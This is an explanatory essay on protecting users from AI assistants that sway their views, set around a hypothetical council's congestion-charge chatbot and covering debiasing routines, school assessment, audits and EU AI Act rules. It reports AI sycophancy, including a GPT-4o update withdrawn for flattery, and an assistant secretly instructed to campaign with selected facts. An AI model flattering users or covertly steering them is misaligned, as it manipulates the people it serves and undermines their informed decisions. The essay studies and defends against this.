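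## Safeguards for users, schools and regulators

The resident can change how she uses an AI assistant, though not how the company trains it. Schools can decide when pupils work without AI, and regulators can make companies show what their assistants do. Researchers have tested some of these measures, but rarely on conversations like hers.

### What the voter can do herself

Before asking an AI about a congestion charge, a user could write down what she thinks of it, how confident she is and why. Suppose she gives the charge a 35% chance of being a good idea, and an hour into the chat she gives it 80%. Her odds have risen from about 0.54 (0.35/0.65) to 4 (0.8/0.2), a factor of 7.4. If a strong, independent argument doubles the odds, she should have heard nearly three more of these for the charge than against it, and she can check the chat to see whether she did. Without the note she would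 have to rely on memory, and people often remember their old opinions as closer to their new ones than they were.

The closest test of this step is the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where choosing before seeing the AI's suggestion was one of three designs that together reduced over-reliance. But she should probably keep the note to herself, because a sycophantic assistant that reads it may just agree.

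She could then ask for the strongest case against her new view. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed people with firm views on capital punishment two studies that reached opposite conclusions. People still became more extreme when told to be fair and unbiased, but not when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had come out the other way. Asking a specific question seems to help more than resolving to be open-minded. The small exam study by Palod and colleagues also gave some support to showing people both sides.

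If she asks the same assistant for the opposing case, whatever slanted its first answer may slant this one too. To counter sycophancy, she can open a new chat and claim to hold the opposite view, so that any bias towards agreeing with her favours the other side. If it agrees with her in both chats, she also learns that its agreement isn't evidence that she is right. But this won't help if the council has told the assistant to support the charge whatever she says.

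To find out what the chat left out, the resident needs a source with different interests, such as the drivers' association or her sister, who has a shop. The best evidence that this could work comes from experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues, in which a second model corrected the first, although the second model knew the first one's secret instructions. The resident could paste her chat into another company's assistant and ask what is missing, but this is untested, and her sister would probably notice sooner that the chat left out shopkeepers.

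The next day, she could try to explain the charge on paper without help. If she tried straight after the chat, she might just repeat its sentences. Writing the explanation would show her what she doesn't understand, and it should also help her remember the rest. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they could recall. A week later, those who had written it down remembered 56% of it, compared with 42% for those who had reread it. She could remember the explanation without understanding it, so she could also try applying it to a case the chat didn't cover, such as a town with half-empty roads.

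The whole routine might take 45 minutes, which is reasonable when deciding how to vote but too long for checking a bus time. No experiment seems to have tested all of it on a political question. The people who need it most may be the least likely to follow it, since friction was more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort than to those who don't.

### What schools and universities have tried

Many universities have gone back to supervised exams for at least part of a student's mark. The University of Sydney, for example, divides its assessments into secure ones, where staff supervise students and can rule out AI, and open ones, where students may use it.

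Rismanchian and colleagues' results suggest why supervised exams are necessary. After ChatGPT's release, students did better on word problems in unsupervised tests and worse in supervised ones. A teacher who saw only the unsupervised scores would have thought her students were improving. Supervised exams show what students can do alone, and students who expect one have more reason to practise. But it is less clear that bringing back exams makes students learn more, and a two-hour exam is a poor test of whether someone can carry out a long piece of research.

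Other teachers give pupils access to AI in stages. Pupils might first work alone, then get hints, and see full answers only at the end. The results so far are modest. The hint-giving tutor in the high-school experiment by Bastani and colleagues did no harm but didn't raise exam scores, and a similar tutor produced at most a small gain in the Tennessee trial.

Some universities set a level of permitted AI use for each assignment. Leon Furze, Mike Perkins and colleagues reported that when a university in Vietnam piloted one such scale, misconduct cases involving AI fell and marks rose by about 6%. However, the pilot had no comparison group, and cases will fall when a university permits AI use that it used to punish. Students allowed to use AI can also get better marks without learning more.

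Schools have also started to teach pupils about AI. In 2025, Estonia began a national programme called AI Leap, which gives upper-secondary pupils AI tools and trains their teachers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses such teaching only as a proposal whose usefulness depends on the task, the people and the setting. A good test would compare pupils who had the lessons with similar pupils who hadn't, and count how many errors planted in an assistant's answers each group caught a month later.

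Bengio and colleagues describe a similar idea for workplaces, called a reliance drill. A council might slip five wrong figures into 50 AI summaries and see how many its staff notice. The EU's AI Act includes an AI literacy duty, which covers staff at organisations that supply or use AI, but not the public. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the latest amendments make this an "obligation of means", so an organisation must make an effort but doesn't have to guarantee that its staff know enough.

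### How strong the evidence on autonomy is

More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. The report makes no policy recommendations. It defines autonomy roughly as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and act on them. Its section on autonomy covers skills, beliefs and emotional dependence.

One of its main pieces of evidence is a study of colonoscopies in Poland, which it summarises as clinicians becoming about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the earlier rate. This is more worrying than "6%" sounds, but the study was a before-and-after comparison, and something else may have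 changed at those clinics.

The report also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected its mistakes less often if doing so took extra effort or if they liked AI more. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

The evidence on emotional dependence is mixed. Some studies find that heavy users of AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner) are lonelier, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. OpenAI found signs of heightened attachment in about 0.15% of its weekly users. If that rate still holds, 1.8 million of today's 1.2 billion users show such signs, though this doesn't prove that they are being harmed.

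The report by Bengio and colleagues acknowledges that researchers disagree on how to define autonomy when people use AI, rarely see real conversations, and have few long-term studies. It is therefore hard to tell whether someone is adjusting to a new tool or changing permanently, which matters most for children. The report calls it "highly speculative" that many small losses of autonomy could add up to wider social harm.

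That seems a fair verdict, but governments that act now may impose rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may find that many people already depend on AI. Outside checks on developers are attractive because they would produce some of the missing evidence, whatever it shows.

### Checking assistants from outside

In a 2025 independent audit of political leaning, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left, and models seemed less slanted when the researchers told them to be neutral.

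An audit like this measures perceived slant, which can differ from actual slant. Suppose the evidence on the congestion charge favours it by seven points to three. A model that says so will seem biased to opponents and will do badly in any audit that rewards equal space for both sides. An auditor can avoid this by testing for truth-sensitivity instead, using equally strong sets of invented evidence for and against the charge.

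Sycophancy is easier to audit, since the auditor only has to state opposite opinions and count how often the model agrees with both. But developers don't always look for it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company said its pre-release checks hadn't specifically tracked sycophancy, and that users in a trial had seemed to like the new version.

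Auditors also need to test the service people use. Naveed and Fain found that an operator's instructions can make a model far more sycophantic, so auditors would learn little about the council's assistant by testing the model alone.

The council could publish its instructions. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own Claude apps, and xAI started publishing Grok's after the "white genocide" episode, but the businesses and public bodies that build services on these models usually keep theirs private. Disclosure is one of the better-supported measures, because it halved the chatbot's influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Operators who object that their instructions contain security details or trade secrets could give the full text to an auditor and tell users only the aim, e.g. "The council has asked this assistant to support the charge."

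Researchers outside the companies also need data on how people use assistants. Sharma and colleagues could search 1.5 million conversations because half their team worked at Anthropic, while Cheng and colleagues had to rely on 52 people who donated data. Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had acted on a distorted belief or value in 0.018% of conversations. At that rate, an outsider who collected 10,000 conversations would expect to find about two such cases.

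Public reports of AI going wrong can't fill this gap. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 reported incidents and found that those involving over-reliance had increased as people used AI more. But people can only report problems they notice, and they don't usually know when an assistant has steered them.

Private conversations are sensitive, so companies could let approved researchers search them and see only the totals. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a way to request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, and a similar process could work for AI assistants.

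Finally, auditors can test whether an assistant changes people's minds, instead of searching its replies for manipulative wording. Akbulut and colleagues argue that these tests need real people, because manipulation succeeds only if somebody's view changes. The model they tested used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones. Google published results from this work in its safety information for Gemini 3. The researchers released their materials, so outsiders can repeat the tests on other models.

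Such tests need a lot of people if the effect is small. Suppose an auditor wants to detect a lean that raises support for the charge from 50% to 53%. For an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, she needs roughly

2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

people in each group. With only 50 in each group, she could reliably detect only a shift of about 28 points. A large company or a regulator can afford the bigger test, but a university department probably can't repeat it each time a developer releases a new model.

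### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Britain isn't in the EU, so suppose the resident lives in an EU city that plans to charge drivers €5 a day. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI practice only if it meets four conditions, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
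2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. The guidelines mention systems that pick up manipulative techniques from their training data or from people's ratings. They also cite a ruling in EU consumer law that accurate information can mislead people if a company presents it in a distorting way, so an assistant that secretly campaigns for the council with carefully selected facts might meet this condition.

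It might also meet the third if it changes how the resident votes. The distortion has to be substantial, and the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, in which a system is open about its aims and gives people relevant and accurate information. The drivers' association can probably keep its openly one-sided assistant if its information is accurate.

The fourth condition would probably defeat a complaint about the council. The guidelines describe significant harm as a serious effect on someone's physical or psychological health or financial interests. They mention wider harm to society, but mainly as something that can add to these harms. A resident who votes for a €5 charge because of a slanted conversation has been harmed in an important way, but not obviously in her health or finances.

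Under the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot could use subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking without breaking the ban, because it is unlikely to harm them significantly. Significant harm is also hard to test for, because researchers such as Akbulut and colleagues can't ethically expose participants to it. Experiments like theirs can show that an assistant distorts decisions, but they provide only indirect evidence that it would cause significant harm.

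A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so the council might pay nothing. The resident has a right to complain to the national authority, but she would need a reason to suspect the assistant, and she can't see its instructions.

### The duty that names automation bias

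According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system.

This duty doesn't apply yet. The EU had planned to apply it from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, as the National Law Review reports, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

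Even then, the duty won't cover most everyday conversations with a general assistant. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence how people vote in a referendum, so it could cover the council's assistant if the council admitted that this was the assistant's purpose. But the duty would protect only the officials who oversee the assistant, not the resident who talks to it, from trusting it too much.

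Awareness may also achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law puts too much emphasis on the companies that supply AI and doesn't properly address design and working conditions as causes of over-reliance. They also think the duty will be hard to enforce. An official with three minutes per case may understand automation bias and still accept the AI's answer because she has no time to check it.

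### Steering that these rules miss

Several of the cases that cause the most difficulty seem to fall outside both articles:

| Case | Article 5 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The council's assistant secretly campaigns with true facts | Probably outside, for lack of significant harm | Possibly covered from December 2027, but protects only overseers |
| A general assistant leans slightly because of its training data | Probably outside, for lack of a manipulative technique or a large effect on anyone | Outside |
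| An assistant agrees with someone for a year and she becomes too sure of herself | Outside unless this leads to a seriously harmful decision | Outside |
| Someone gradually adopts a model's values as her own | Outside unless this leads to a seriously harmful decision | Outside |

An assistant that nudges 40,000 voters very slightly may change the result of a referendum without harming any one of them enough to fall under Article 5. The guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant to how serious a harm is, but they also say that the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. Akbulut and colleagues say that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society, which is partly why they designed their experiments to detect small effects.

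Gradual steering isn't exempt in principle, because the guidelines count cumulative and lasting effects, including psychological harm. But it is hard to prove, because a regulator would have to connect a technique to a decision, and the decision to a harm, across perhaps hundreds of private conversations. If the person's beliefs have changed but she hasn't yet acted on them, there may be no decision to examine.

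Other EU laws cover parts of the gap. Consumer law can apply without significant harm, so a shop's AI assistant that misleads a customer into buying something may break it, but that law doesn't cover voting. The AI Act also requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, but a label saying so made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 addresses political slant more directly. It tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and suppliers can show compliance partly by disclosing their system prompts. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of bias, so its idea of neutrality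 is politically contested. It covers only what federal agencies buy, and because it forbids only intentional slant, it would not catch a model that favours road charges because transport planners' views were overrepresented in its training data.
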